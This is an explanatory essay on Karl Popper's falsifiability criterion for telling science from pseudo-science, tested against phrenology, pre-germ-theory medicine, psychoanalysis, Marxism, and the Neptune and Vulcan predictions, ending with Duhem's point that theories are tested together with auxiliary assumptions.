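# Testability as the mark of science: Popper's criterion and the cases of phrenology and medicine before germ theory

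## What a criterion of science is meant to do

In the philosophy of science, the demarcation problem is how to tell science from what is not science, especially from what falsely passes for it. The best-known answer comes from the Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994), who held that a theory belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation would contradict it. The problem is much older than Popper. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem* recounts that in Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks how anyone could tell a true physician from a false one and concludes that only another physician could.

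Phrenology was the doctrine that the mind consists of separate faculties, such as caution or love of one's children, each with its own organ in the brain. Phrenologists held that a large organ raises the skull above it, so a trained examiner can read character by feeling the head. The physician Franz Joseph Gall began lecturing on these ideas in Vienna in 1796. Phrenology's popularity in Britain and the United States peaked between the 1820s and the 1840s, and some people still paid to have their heads read in the early twentieth century.

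Before germ theory, medicine was based for some two thousand years on the four humours: blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile. The Hippocratic writers of the fifth and fourth centuries BC, and Galen in the second century AD, attributed health and illness to the balance among these fluids. Physicians still bled patients well into the nineteenth century. Many also attributed epidemics to miasma (air corrupted by decaying matter) until Louis Pasteur, Robert Koch and others showed between the 1860s and the 1880s that specific micro-organisms cause specific diseases.

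Phrenology and humoral medicine both explained a great deal. A phrenologist could account for a murderer or a musical child, and a humoral physician could explain nearly any fever. What, if anything, made these doctrines unscientific? Being wrong is not enough, because many theories in the history of physics were wrong too.

### Four contrasts

The word "unscientific" covers at least four different complaints, and people slide from one to another without noticing.

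Of the possible marks of non-science, falsehood is the easiest to rule out. In the lecture *Science* (1957), Popper remarked that science often errs and that a pseudo-science may stumble on the truth. In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, Popper (1983) gave Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom as an example of scientific error. Physicists soon found the model to be false, but it remains a perfectly good scientific hypothesis. Astrology is an example of a pseudo-science that was partly right. Astrologers had long held that the heavenly bodies influence events on earth, and Galileo rejected the correct idea that the moon causes the tides, probably because it sounded like astrology.

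Pseudo-science also differs from incompetent science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008) illustrates the difference with three biochemists imagined by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The first botches a single experiment on a muscle protein. The second does sloppy work on all sorts of topics. The third runs one sloppy experiment after another and takes each one as proof that the protein has a role which no other scientist accepts. In ordinary usage, only the third is doing pseudo-science, because only the third uses bad work to support a deviant doctrine.

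A pseudo-science is roughly a doctrine that its supporters present as reliable science when it is not, though philosophers still dispute the exact definition. Metaphysics, in the sense used here, consists of claims about the world that no observation bears on. Unlike pseudo-science, it need not involve pretence, since a metaphysician may openly admit this. Popper valued some metaphysics, such as atomism, which helped science even though it was pure speculation for most of its history.

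The charge that a theory is false and the charge that it is pseudo-science require different evidence. Anatomists can prove phrenology false by showing that the skull does not follow the shape of the brain, but they cannot tell from anatomy alone whether it was also a pseudo-science, or from what date.

### Five terms and a bad knee

Take a man who holds that whenever his knee aches, it rains the next day.

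His claim is *falsifiable* because it can, as a matter of logic, conflict with a possible observation, such as an ache on Monday followed by a dry Tuesday. Popper called a statement describing such an event a potential falsifier. That statement need not be true. If rain always follows the ache, the claim is both true and falsifiable. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper counted the forecast "It will rain here tomorrow" as empirical, but not the statement that it will rain or not rain here tomorrow, since nothing could refute the second.

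A claim is *falsified* when people accept an observation that contradicts it and therefore judge it false. For example, a forecast of rain on Tuesday is falsified if the rain gauge in the garden is dry that day and the neighbours agree that no rain fell. Critics have often confused "falsified" with "falsifiable", which long annoyed Popper. Whether a claim is falsifiable depends on logic alone, whereas a determined defender can dispute any actual falsification.

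A claim is *testable in practice* if somebody can check it with the instruments, cases and methods of the time. Suppose the man adds that his great-grandfather's knee behaved in the same way. This claim is as falsifiable as the one about his own knee, but nobody seems to have kept a record of his great-grandfather's aches. If someone finds a diary that recorded them, the same claim becomes testable in practice.

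Predicting a rain gauge reading from a man's aching knee requires *auxiliary assumptions*, which are further assumptions about instruments or conditions. Here they include that the gauge does not leak, that no tree shelters it, and that the man reports his aches honestly. If the prediction fails, one of these assumptions may be wrong. Pouring a cup of water into the gauge will show whether it leaks.

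Suppose that after the dry Tuesday the man explains that Monday's ache was the wrong sort, and that only the next day's weather shows which sort it was. This is an *ad hoc change*, one that saves a claim from a failed prediction without adding anything new to look for. It would have been more honourable to say that the knee responds to falling air pressure, which often but not always brings rain. The knee should then ache whenever the barometer drops, and anyone with a barometer could check.

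### Sentences, theories, practices, communities

The dry ache raises the question of whether a criterion of science applies to what people assert or to what they do. The man's original sentence is still falsifiable, and the fault lies in how he treated it.

Popper wanted his criterion to cover both theories and the way people treat them. In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) wrote that logic may settle whether a statement is testable, but not "whether anyone exerts himself to test it". Even if classical mechanics is scientific, a physicist who shields it from all criticism is behaving in the opposite of a scientific way. Popper therefore added rules of method to the logical criterion, chiefly that no other rule may protect a statement from falsification. Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague in London and later his critic, objected to this approach. In *Science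 and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) argued that if the test is whether people are prepared to name in advance what would refute their theories, it separates scientific methods from unscientific ones but does not classify the theories themselves.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists proposals by other philosophers that apply the label to research programmes, practices, particular inquiries or whole groups of inquirers. A. A. Derksen applied it to the individual pseudo-scientist, arguing that only a person can have pretensions. Tom Settle had already given a reason to look at groups rather than individuals. He argued that a magician in a society without writing may reason as well as any chemist but lacks a setting in which colleagues criticise one another.

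A criterion of science can be applied to statements, practices or communities, and the choice can change the verdict. If a phrenologist's statement about a particular skull is falsifiable, but most phrenologists explain away every head that does not fit and only a few take measurements, then the statement meets the criterion, the common practice does not, and the community is a mixed case. Similarly, "Bleeding cures this fever" looks testable, but a profession could repeat it for centuries without testing it. Anyone who asks whether phrenology or humoral medicine "was scientific" therefore has to specify what they are judging.

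### From metaphysics to pseudo-science

In print, the young Popper began with a debate about metaphysics rather than with quackery. The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists around Moritz Schlick, had set the terms of that debate. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, members of the Circle held around 1930 that a statement has meaning only if observation could verify it, that is, establish it as true. Schlick asked for "conclusive verification". Friedrich Waismann went further and identified the meaning of a statement with the method of its verification. On this view, sentences about the Absolute are meaningless, and so neither true nor false.

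Popper objected that the verification criterion excludes physics as well as metaphysical claims about the Absolute. A law of nature covers every case, past and future, so no finite number of observations can establish that it is true. Schlick had seen this difficulty and accepted that a law is, strictly speaking, a prescription for forming statements rather than a statement itself. Popper thought this consequence refuted the criterion, and Rudolf Carnap, another leading member of the Circle, later conceded that excluding the laws had been a mistake.

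Popper's criterion separates scientific statements from other meaningful ones, though many readers took him to be offering falsifiability as a better test of *meaning*. It fails as a test of meaning because an unfalsifiable sentence can have a falsifiable denial. Popper's own example is "There is a ceremony whose exact performance forces the devil to appear". No number of failures refutes this, since the performers may have got some detail wrong. But a single appearance would refute its denial, "No ceremony forces the devil to appear". If unfalsifiable sentences were meaningless, the first sentence would be meaningless even though its denial was meaningful, which is absurd.

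Popper's account of what his criterion was for changed over the years. In *Ein Kriterium des empirischen Charakters theoretischer Systeme*, a two-page note of 1933 (1932 in the publisher's catalogue), he asked how to tell "empirical-scientific" assertions from "metaphysical" ones. In *Logik der Forschung* (1934, though dated 1935), the German original of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he also wanted to separate the empirical sciences from mathematics and logic. As Bárdos and Tuboly (2025) point out in *Science, Pseudoscience, and the Demarcation Problem*, the book never mentions pseudo-science or any of its stock examples, though homeopathy and parapsychology were both flourishing. In a Cambridge lecture of 1953, printed in 1957, Popper said that his aim had been to distinguish science from pseudo-science ever since 1919, when the followers of Marx, Freud and Adler seemed to find confirmation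 wherever they looked. In an essay of 1962, he distinguished science from pseudo-science, metaphysics, logic and pure mathematics together.

Popper's 1953 story may well be accurate. He also recalled going into print only as a critic of Wittgenstein's criterion of meaning, which would explain the vocabulary of the early texts. But he told the story thirty-four years after the events, and the publications of the 1930s do not support it.

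Popper's criterion was meant to separate science from metaphysics in 1933 and from pseudo-science in 1957, and this change of purpose matters more than the biography. Metaphysical claims, as Popper understood them, cannot be checked against observation, so a criterion that requires claims to be checkable is well suited to picking them out. Pseudo-sciences tend to make many claims that can be checked. Astrologers make predictions all the time, and investigators have shown many of these predictions to be false. A criterion that works well for identifying metaphysics could therefore work badly for identifying pseudo-science.

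### Trying a criterion on the past

We can test a criterion of science against particular cases, because philosophers agree far more about these than about the general criteria for deciding them, which Hansson calls a puzzle. Nearly everyone counts Newtonian mechanics as science and astrology as non-science. A criterion that reverses either verdict is doubtful, however elegant it is. Cases on which opinion is less settled, or which moved between science and non-science over time, are even more useful because rival criteria lead to different verdicts on them.

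Popper resisted part of this, arguing that what to call "science" is a matter of convention and that a theory of method is a proposal, which historical facts cannot refute. He had a point, since scientists who cling to refuted theories do not show that they ought to, just as drivers who speed do not refute a speed limit. But Popper also invited scientists to compare the definition with their own idea of their aims, and he supported it with a long list of episodes, from the ancient atomists to the discovery of the positron, in which a refutation had led to a new theory. History therefore bears on whether to accept his proposal. If the most successful scientists turned out to have broken the rule in the course of succeeding, it would be hard to go on recommending it. The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn attacked Popper's view along these lines, having found nothing in the historical record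 that resembled falsification as the methodologists described it.

All such appeals risk hindsight. Scientific standing depends on the date. Newton's theory of gravity was excellent science in the nineteenth century, but in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's view, someone who insisted today that it is exactly true would be defending a pseudo-science. The historical record is also less reliable than it looks. Lakatos complained that accounts of crucial experiments refuting theories are "fabricated long after the theory has been abandoned", and Popper, who disagreed with that complaint, admitted that physicists took years to agree on the importance of Michelson's experiments on the speed of light. Even the agreed verdicts may depend partly on which side won. The Catholic Church banned Copernicus's theory as pseudo-scientific in 1616, and the Soviet Communist Party banned Mendelian genetics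 on the same grounds in 1949.

The remedy is to ask what people could have observed, counted or compared when they made their claims. Sometimes they could have done more than one would guess. In 1784 a royal commission in Paris, with Benjamin Franklin among its members, examined Franz Mesmer's supposed healing force, "animal magnetism". Antoine Lavoisier designed most of the trials, in which neither the subjects nor the investigators knew whether a given treatment was real or a sham. We can fairly hold a Paris physician who bled patients in the 1820s to that standard, but not Galen.

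## Popper's view: science forbids something

Popper's case for his criterion starts from a contrast between the psychology and the physics he encountered in Vienna in 1919. The theories of Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, and Alfred Adler, who traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority, seemed able to explain anything a person might do. A few photographs could have refuted Albert Einstein's theory of gravitation.

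Popper helped Adler with social work among children in the city's working-class districts. In his 1953 lecture, Popper recalled telling Adler about a case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory. Adler immediately explained it in terms of inferiority, without having seen the child. Popper asked how he could be so sure, and Adler appealed to his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that this new case had presumably made the experience thousand-and-one-fold.

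Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian can say that the first man suffers from repression and that the second has achieved sublimation, the turning of a drive to a higher purpose. An Adlerian can say that both men feel inferior, and that one had to prove to himself that he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper could not think of any behaviour that either theory would fail to fit. If a theory would have fitted a case whichever way it turned out, the fit is no reason to believe the theory, though admirers of Freud and Adler took the fact that their theories always fitted as the strongest argument for them.

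According to Einstein's theory, the sun bends light that passes close to it, so a star seen at the sun's edge appears shifted outwards by about 1.75 seconds of arc, roughly a two-thousandth of a degree. A Newtonian would predict half that shift, about 0.87 seconds, if light is a stream of particles with weight, and no shift if gravity does not act on light. The sun's glare normally hides such stars, but during a total eclipse astronomers can photograph them and compare the plates with photographs of the same stars taken at night. Arthur Eddington's expedition did this in 1919, and the measurements it relied on were much nearer to Einstein's figure than to the Newtonian one.

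The risk impressed Popper. He wrote that if the plates had definitely shown no shift, the theory would simply have been refuted. Few of the students around him would have said they believed Einstein, so the theory's appeal was not that it was true.

The example may make Popper's general account of science look more accurate than it is. In that account, scientists guess, test and guess again, and passing a test never makes a theory more probable. Norton (2025), in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, writes that this simple model fits even Einstein's work poorly, and that scientists depend throughout on evidence that supports theories more or less strongly. Popper's narrower point holds even if Norton is right about how Einstein and other physicists reasoned, because Einstein's theory was incompatible with some of the photographs that Eddington might have brought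 home.

### What a law rules out

No number of black ravens proves that all ravens are black, since the next one may be white, but one accepted report of a white raven contradicts that claim. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) built his criterion on this asymmetry between proof and refutation.

If a theory T and a description C of the starting conditions together entail a prediction P, and P is false, then T and C cannot both be true. Logicians call this form of argument *modus tollens*. It does not depend on the assumption that the future will resemble the past. Popper prized it for that reason, because he accepted David Hume's argument that observed cases never logically justify a conclusion about unobserved ones. Modus tollens does not show whether T or C is false, a difficulty that Popper's critics have emphasized.

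Popper read every law of nature as a prohibition, and wrote of such laws that "the more they prohibit the more they say". On this reading, the law of conservation of energy means that no perpetual motion machine exists, and a law about electric charge means that no charge exists other than multiples of the elementary charge.

Popper defined this idea using what he called *basic statements*. A basic statement asserts that a particular observable event happens at a particular place and time, for instance that a white raven is sitting on the roof of Vienna's cathedral at noon today. Basic statements include every such statement that does not contradict itself, whether true or false, so many of them contradict one another. A theory is falsifiable if it contradicts at least one basic statement, and the basic statements it contradicts are its potential falsifiers. The theory permits all the others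 but need not imply them. For example, "All ravens are black" permits a black raven on the roof without implying that there is one.

Popper considered requiring only that a theory yield predictions, but found that this let in too much. A theory yields no predictions about particular events without starting conditions. Once these are allowed, even arithmetic passes, since from "Twice two is four" and "Here is a black raven" it follows that here is a raven. A stricter rule would require predictions that don't follow from the starting conditions alone. That excludes arithmetic but not metaphysics. From "Every occurrence has a cause" and "A catastrophe is occurring here" it follows that this catastrophe has a cause, which goes beyond the starting conditions but gives an observer nothing to look for. Neither the arithmetical statement nor the metaphysical one rules out any basic statement, so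 Popper's definition excludes both.

Some critics objected that observers make mistakes, so nobody can refute a law with any more certainty than they can prove it. Popper thought they were confusing the logic of refutation with the decision to accept an observation. Logically, a single statement about the orbit of Mercury can contradict Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but no number of such statements can entail those laws. Whether to accept the statement about Mercury is a separate decision, and on this Popper agreed with the critics almost entirely. He noted that most people who dissected hearts before William Harvey discovered the circulation of the blood saw what they expected to see. Anyone who doubts a basic statement can test it by drawing further predictions from it. In principle this could go on for ever, but in practice investigators stop at some point and accept the risk of being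 wrong.

### Circles and ellipses

Falsifiability comes in degrees. The hypothesis that all planets move in circles is more falsifiable than the hypothesis that they all move in ellipses. A circle is a special case of an ellipse, so any observations that refute the ellipse hypothesis also refute the circle hypothesis, but a planet moving in a non-circular ellipse would refute only the circle hypothesis. The circle hypothesis therefore has more potential falsifiers and, in Popper's terms, more *content*.

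Popper also compared theories by how many observations it takes to refute them. Three quantities fix a circle on a flat sheet, two for the position of its centre and one for its radius. Any three positions of a planet that do not lie in a straight line will fit some circle, so it takes a fourth to refute the hypothesis that the orbit is circular. An ellipse has five adjustable quantities, two for its centre, two for its length and breadth, and one for its tilt. An astronomer can usually fit an ellipse to five positions and needs a sixth to refute it. Popper argued that physicists who ask for a simple theory are really asking for one that takes fewer observations to refute.

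Kepler's law is stricter than the claim that a planet's orbit is some ellipse, because it also puts the sun at one focus. That leaves only three adjustable quantities, so a fourth position can refute the law. This added condition makes the law as easy to refute as the claim that the orbit is a circle whose centre may lie anywhere.

The more content a theory has, the less probable it is. A circle is a kind of ellipse, so the hypothesis that the planets move in circles cannot be more probable than the hypothesis that they move in ellipses. In general, a hypothesis cannot be more probable than another that it entails. A scientist who wanted above all to be right would therefore do best to say as little as possible. Popper concluded that scientists instead seek bold, improbable theories that survive serious attempts to refute them. He called such a theory *corroborated*, a term that describes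 only how it has stood up to tests so far. A corroborated theory may not be true, or even probable, and the next test may overturn it.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought that this could not account for the use people make of science. According to Norton, he objected that corroboration concerns only a theory's past performance, so it cannot make it rational to rely on the theory tomorrow. An engineer designing a bridge needs to know that steel will go on behaving as it has. In a passage quoted by Sepetyi (2024) in *The Demarcation Problem*, Popper said that when we choose the best-tested theory as a basis for action we do rely on it, "in some sense of the word", while bearing in mind that something may go wrong. This is sensible advice, but it does not explain why a good record should make a theory more reliable in future, so Salmon's objection seems to stand.

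### The rules of the game

Popper thought of scientific method as a set of rules, like those of chess, that people adopt because they want to play a certain game. A chess player who refuses to admit checkmate breaks the rules of chess but no law of logic. Under Popper's rules, somebody who decides that a theory needs no further tests "retires from the game". Scientists also may not drop a theory that has passed its tests unless they have a good reason, such as a failed prediction or a rival that is easier to test.

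Popper wanted tests to be severe. Testers should look for predictions that the accepted theory contradicts, as Einstein's figure for the bending of starlight contradicted Newton's. They also have to agree beforehand on which observations would count against the theory being tested. Popper asked what a patient could say or do that would refute psychoanalysis itself, rather than one analyst's diagnosis, and whether analysts had ever discussed the question. Concepts such as "ambivalence" made him doubt that they could agree on an answer, since almost any behaviour towards a father is consistent with both loving and hating him.

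When an experiment goes against a theory, its defenders can add an assumption to save the theory, redefine a term, doubt the experimenter, or say that a cleverer theorist will explain the result one day. Popper admitted that logic forbids none of these responses, so he laid down rules against them.

Redefinition can be the hardest evasion to spot. Suppose chemists find a metal that resembles lead in everything but its melting point. They could say that it is not lead, because lead by definition melts at a certain temperature. No experiment could then refute the law that lead melts at that temperature. Popper allowed changes of definition, but he insisted that scientists treat the result as a new theory and examine it afresh.

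Doubting the experimenter is sometimes right. Popper held that only an effect others can reproduce falsifies a theory, so a few stray reports are not enough. In the 1920s the American physicist Dayton Miller repeated Albert Michelson's experiment, which had looked for signs of the earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Michelson had found none, and neither had Miller in earlier trials, but this time Miller got a positive result. Later tests by others were negative, and physicists attributed Miller's result to some unknown error. Popper's rules allowed this because further experiments had failed to reproduce the result.

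On Popper's account, an added assumption is acceptable if it makes the whole theory more testable. His example of a bad one was George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz's proposal that bodies shrink slightly in the direction of their motion through the ether, by just enough to hide the effect Michelson had been looking for. In 1934 Popper wrote that this proposal had no falsifiable consequences. He later conceded in a footnote to the English edition that this was a mistake, which the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum had pointed out. The proposal was testable, though less so than Einstein's special theory of relativity. Popper kept the example to show that changes can be more or less ad hoc, which means that applying the rule takes judgement.

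### How Marxism lost its standing

Popper thought that no observation could have contradicted the theories of Freud and Adler, though some critics think that Freud's theories were testable and failed their tests. Marx's theory of history, by contrast, began as science in Popper's view. According to Popper, some of its early formulations, including Marx's account of the "coming social revolution", yielded testable predictions, and events falsified them. Marx's followers then saved the theory by reinterpreting both it and the evidence until the two agreed, which made the theory irrefutable.

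The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Popper put the general point as a rule of method in his 1974 replies to critics: people must accept falsification, and a doctrine whose supporters refuse to do so is no longer scientific. Bárdos and Tuboly infer that, on Popper's view, a person can become a pseudo-scientist just by clinging to a scientific theory that others have rejected.

The Russian revolution of 1917 illustrates how to tell an honest revision of Marxism from a dodge. Many Marxists had expected the workers' revolution to begin in the advanced industrial countries. Suppose a follower explains that capitalism breaks first at its weakest link. If he can say beforehand how to recognise a weak link, and will count it against the theory if the next revolution breaks out somewhere else, he has made the theory more testable. If he identifies the weak link only by seeing where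 the revolution happened, the change is ad hoc. Popper charged Marx's followers with making ad hoc revisions. To establish this, a historian would have to examine the revisions one by one, which Popper does not do in his brief remarks in the lecture.

Popper also had moral reasons for leaving Marxism. Watkins (1997), in a memoir of Popper, recounts that in 1919 he saw unarmed young Socialists shot outside a police station during a demonstration that Communists had engineered. Popper blamed the police less than he blamed a doctrine that accepted violence as a step towards a better society. This moral objection is independent of whether Marx's theory was good science.

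### One criterion or two?

Popper's verdict on Marxism is hard to reconcile with some of his own definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to passages in which he made falsifiability a matter of logical form alone. In 1974 he required only that a statement be "logically incompatible with some basic statements", and in 1989, in what is apparently his last account, he again said that the criterion concerns only the logical structure of sentences. On that reading, a statement cannot lose its scientific status. Yet Popper also wrote in 1974 that metaphysical ideas often become testable theories, and he held that Marxism had changed from a testable theory into an untestable one.

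Sepetyi defends Popper by arguing that the criterion always had two sides. A theory must entail something that observation could contradict, and its adherents must be ready to give it up if observation does contradict it. If they are determined to save it whatever the evidence, it is unfalsifiable in practice, whatever its logical form. Popper's early book supports this reading. He granted there that the logical form of a system can't show whether it is empirical, and that one has to look at the methods people apply to it. Even his first impressions in 1919 concerned people's attitudes as well as their theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he was struck by the critical spirit he found in Einstein but not in Marx, Freud and Adler.

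Popper's view seems clearer when described as two criteria, one for statements and one for conduct. The criterion for statements is logical, and it comes first because nobody can accept the refutation of a claim that nothing could refute. It can also explain some of the cases in which Popper said a theory had gained or lost scientific status. When Marx's followers reinterpreted his predictions, they arguably replaced his theory with a vaguer one under the same name. The old theory is still falsifiable, and false, while the new one may not be falsifiable. Atomism became falsifiable when chemists and physicists gave atoms definite weights and sizes, since they could then work out what would follow if those values were wrong. But a person who keeps every word of a theory and ignores results that contradict it has not changed the theory, so only the criterion for conduct applies to him.

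Whoever uses Popper to condemn a doctrine therefore has to study what its defenders claimed, if the charge is that no observation could conflict with it, or what they did when a prediction failed, if the charge is that they dodged refutation.

### What the criterion leaves open

Popper did not want to stop people from thinking about unfalsifiable ideas. He compared Freud's account of the Ego, the Super-ego and the Id with Homer's stories of the gods. The comparison was partly an insult, but he also thought that nearly all scientific theories had begun as myths, and that Empedocles' story of how living things arose by trial and error anticipated the theory of evolution. He believed that much of what Freud and Adler had seen was of considerable importance and might one day find a place in a testable psychology.

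Falsifiability is also not evidence that a claim is true. Sepetyi gives the example of the claim that all elephants weigh less than one kilogram, which is easy to falsify and false. Sepetyi infers that falsifiability is necessary for a claim to belong to empirical science but not sufficient, and that Popper never needed it to be sufficient. Some critics think this concedes too much, since astrologers and flat-earthers also make claims that observation can contradict.

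Popper's logical criterion requires only that every scientific statement be *capable* of being tested, whether or not anyone has tested it. A physician's claim that bleeding shortens a fever meets this requirement even if no physician has ever compared bled patients with unbled ones. One may still criticize the physician for not testing the claim.

Popper found it hard to say whether Darwin's theory of natural selection was falsifiable. In his 1976 autobiography he wrote that "Darwinism is not a testable scientific theory, but a metaphysical research program". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the theory seemed to him close to the tautology that survivors survive. If "the fittest" means those that leave the most offspring, then the fittest leave the most offspring by definition, and no observation could contradict it. Evolutionary scientists objected that the theory had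 led to many predictions that had passed tests in the field and in the laboratory. For example, a biologist can predict that where soot has blackened the trees, birds will eat more pale moths than dark ones, and observation could prove this false.

In a lecture at Darwin College, Cambridge, in 1977, Popper withdrew the charge and said that natural selection was testable, though "difficult to test". The retraction does him credit, and his own rules required him to accept criticism. It also shows how easily such judgements can go wrong. Popper had judged the theory by a slogan, "survival of the fittest", instead of looking at what biologists deduced from it about particular animals.

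### White ravens and a missing planet

Statements that something exists are a problem for the logical criterion. A zoologist might say "There are white ravens," yet no basic statement contradicts this, since there is always somewhere else to look. One white raven would prove the statement, but no number of black ones can refute it, which is the reverse of how laws work. Popper accepted this and classed such statements, taken by themselves, as metaphysical.

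Chemists used the periodic table to infer that undiscovered elements must exist. Popper replied to this example that an existence claim can add to a theory's testable content when it is part of that theory. Searches for element 72, now called hafnium, failed until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom. Chemists then had something definite to look for, and Bohr could have been wrong about it. Similarly, in medicine, the claim "Some living thing causes cholera" cannot be refuted, because the thing might always be too small or too scarce to have been found. But the claim "This bacillus is in the gut of every cholera patient" would be refuted by a single patient without it.

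Norton objects that chemists once had no reason to rule out an undiscovered element between nitrogen and oxygen, and that the idea was nothing like a belief in ghosts, even though no search could have refuted it. Popper could accept that difference, since he did not use "metaphysical" as an insult. But his usage is still odd, because a chemist who wondered whether such an element existed was surely thinking about chemistry.

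The logician Carl Hempel raised further difficulties, which Norton illustrates with his own examples. "All electrons have spin one half" (spin is a fixed property of each kind of particle) is falsifiable, because one electron with a different spin would refute it. Its denial, "Some electron does not have spin one half", is not falsifiable, because nobody can check every electron. Norton jokes that a physicist who considers the denial has accidentally stopped doing science.

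Popper had pointed out this feature himself in 1934, and it does not harm his criterion, because the criterion is not meant as a test of meaning. In practice, a physicist who rejects the law will also seldom say only that an exception exists somewhere. She will describe an experiment in which electrons of a certain kind show a different spin, and others can repeat it and find that she is wrong.

A related difficulty is that Popper's definition cannot exclude an untestable claim added to a testable theory. If someone adds "and the Absolute is perfect" to Newton's theory of gravity, the combined theory is still falsifiable, because whatever contradicts Newton's theory also contradicts the combination. Popper's rule about added assumptions does exclude the extra clause, because the clause gives the theory no new potential falsifiers.

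Finally, Hempel argued that a falsifiable statement can have unfalsifiable consequences. In the nineteenth century, astronomers could not fully account for Mercury's motion with Newton's theory, and some proposed that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was disturbing it. The claim that Vulcan, with a given mass and orbit, explained the discrepancy was falsifiable. But it entails that Newton's theory can account for Mercury's motion in some way, and nobody could refute that, because there might always be a way that everyone had overlooked.

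A testable claim can entail an untestable one because a conclusion may contain less than its premises. "It will rain here tomorrow" entails "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow", which no observation could refute. The inference is harmless in this simple case, but Norton worries that in complicated research people may pass from a testable claim to an untestable one without noticing. The Vulcan case shows how this can happen. When the planet failed to appear where astronomers had calculated it should, a loyal Newtonian could have fallen back on the weaker claim that somebody would eventually find the right explanation. Popper also had a rule for this: scientists may disregard a bare appeal to "logical derivations to be discovered in the future". Einstein's theory of gravitation accounted for Mercury's motion in 1915, with no extra planet.

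## The view that theories are tested in groups and over time

The astronomers who searched for Vulcan had good reason to expect to find it. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier attributed the odd motion of Uranus to an unseen planet, and observers found that planet, Neptune, almost exactly where he had predicted. In 1859 he attributed Mercury's odd motion to another unseen planet, Vulcan.

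A failed prediction does not show which assumption to give up. Several of Popper's critics therefore concluded from cases like these that scientists test groups of theories together, and that it may take decades to find out whether someone was right to defend one of them.

### One planet found, one not

In the early nineteenth century, Uranus was the outermost known planet. Astronomers calculated its path from Newton's laws, allowing for the pull of the other planets, but Uranus kept straying from it. They considered several explanations. Le Verrier assumed that Newton's laws were correct and the list of planets was incomplete. Working backwards from the deviations, he calculated the mass and position an unknown planet would need to cause them. John Couch Adams made a similar calculation in England.

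Le Verrier presented his results to the Academy in Paris on 31 August 1846. French astronomers showed little enthusiasm for a search, so on 18 September he wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin observatory. Galle saw the planet on 23 September, the day the letter arrived, according to *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017). According to *Game of Orbits* (2018), Le Verrier later calculated that his prediction had been off by 52 minutes of arc, less than twice the width of the full moon. Adams's earlier prediction was off by about ten degrees.

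Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, so the point where the planet comes closest to the sun moves forward. Seen from the earth, this point advances by about 5,600 seconds of arc a century. The slow wobble of the earth's axis causes most of this, and the pull of the other planets causes most of the rest. In 1859 Le Verrier found 38 seconds a century that he could not explain. In 1882 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb raised the figure to about 43 seconds, little more than a hundredth of a degree.

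Le Verrier tried what had worked before. According to *The contrivance of Neptune* (2016), he was unwilling to give up Newtonian gravity and predicted another planet inside Mercury's orbit, or at least a belt of smaller bodies. Observers reported many sightings of the planet, called Vulcan, over the following decades. *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014) lists eclipse expeditions in 1901, 1905 and 1908 that were partly meant to look for it, but nobody produced credible evidence. A few opponents of Einstein kept promoting Vulcan even after his theory had explained Mercury's motion without it.

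Some astronomers preferred to change the law of gravity. In Newton's law, the force between two bodies weakens with the square of the distance between them. As *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (2024) explains, Asaph Hall showed that raising the distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2 would account for the missing 43 seconds. Hall was right that the law was at fault, but Einstein replaced the whole theory rather than adjusting one number in it.

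In 1859 nobody could have told from their logical form that one of Le Verrier's rescues of Newton's theory was sound and the other was not. Both kept Newton's laws and added a body that astronomers could look for. Vulcan was therefore as acceptable as Neptune under Popper's rule that an added assumption should make a theory more testable. Vulcan was harder to look for because the sun's glare hid that part of the sky, and Le Verrier's fallback, a belt of small bodies, would have been harder still to rule out. But an astronomer who refused to look for Vulcan for those reasons would only have been guessing that it wasn't there.

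### What a failed prediction refutes

The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a text from the first years of the twentieth century, explained why such cases arise. Let T be the theory under test, here Newton's laws. Let A be the auxiliary assumptions, such as the number and masses of the planets, the absence of any other important force, and the accuracy of the telescopes. Let O be the predicted observation, here the position of Uranus on a certain night. The argument is the modus tollens on which Popper relied, with A written in:

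- If T and A are both true, O is true.
- O is false.
- Therefore T is false, or A is false, or both are.

Logic alone does not settle whether the theory (T), the accompanying assumptions (A), or both are false. A was false in the case of Uranus, because there was one more planet than astronomers had assumed, while T was false in the case of Mercury. Since A contains many assumptions, even someone sure that T is true still has to find out which assumption is wrong.

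Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor rather than a watchmaker. A watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel by itself, but a doctor can't dissect the patient and has to work out the cause of an illness from its effects on the whole body.

Duhem's best-known example concerns light. Newton had supposed that light consists of tiny projectiles, which his theory implied would travel faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water. François Arago, who had proposed the experiment, thought that such a result would disprove the projectile theory. Duhem replied that it counted against Newton's optics as a whole, including his assumptions about how water attracts and repels the projectiles. Physicists who cared enough could have built another projectile theory that agreed with Foucault's result. The result also didn't prove that light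 is a wave, since nobody can be sure of having thought of every possible theory. Duhem's caution looks better in hindsight than Arago's confidence, because in 1905 Einstein proposed that light does come in particles, though of a different kind from Newton's.

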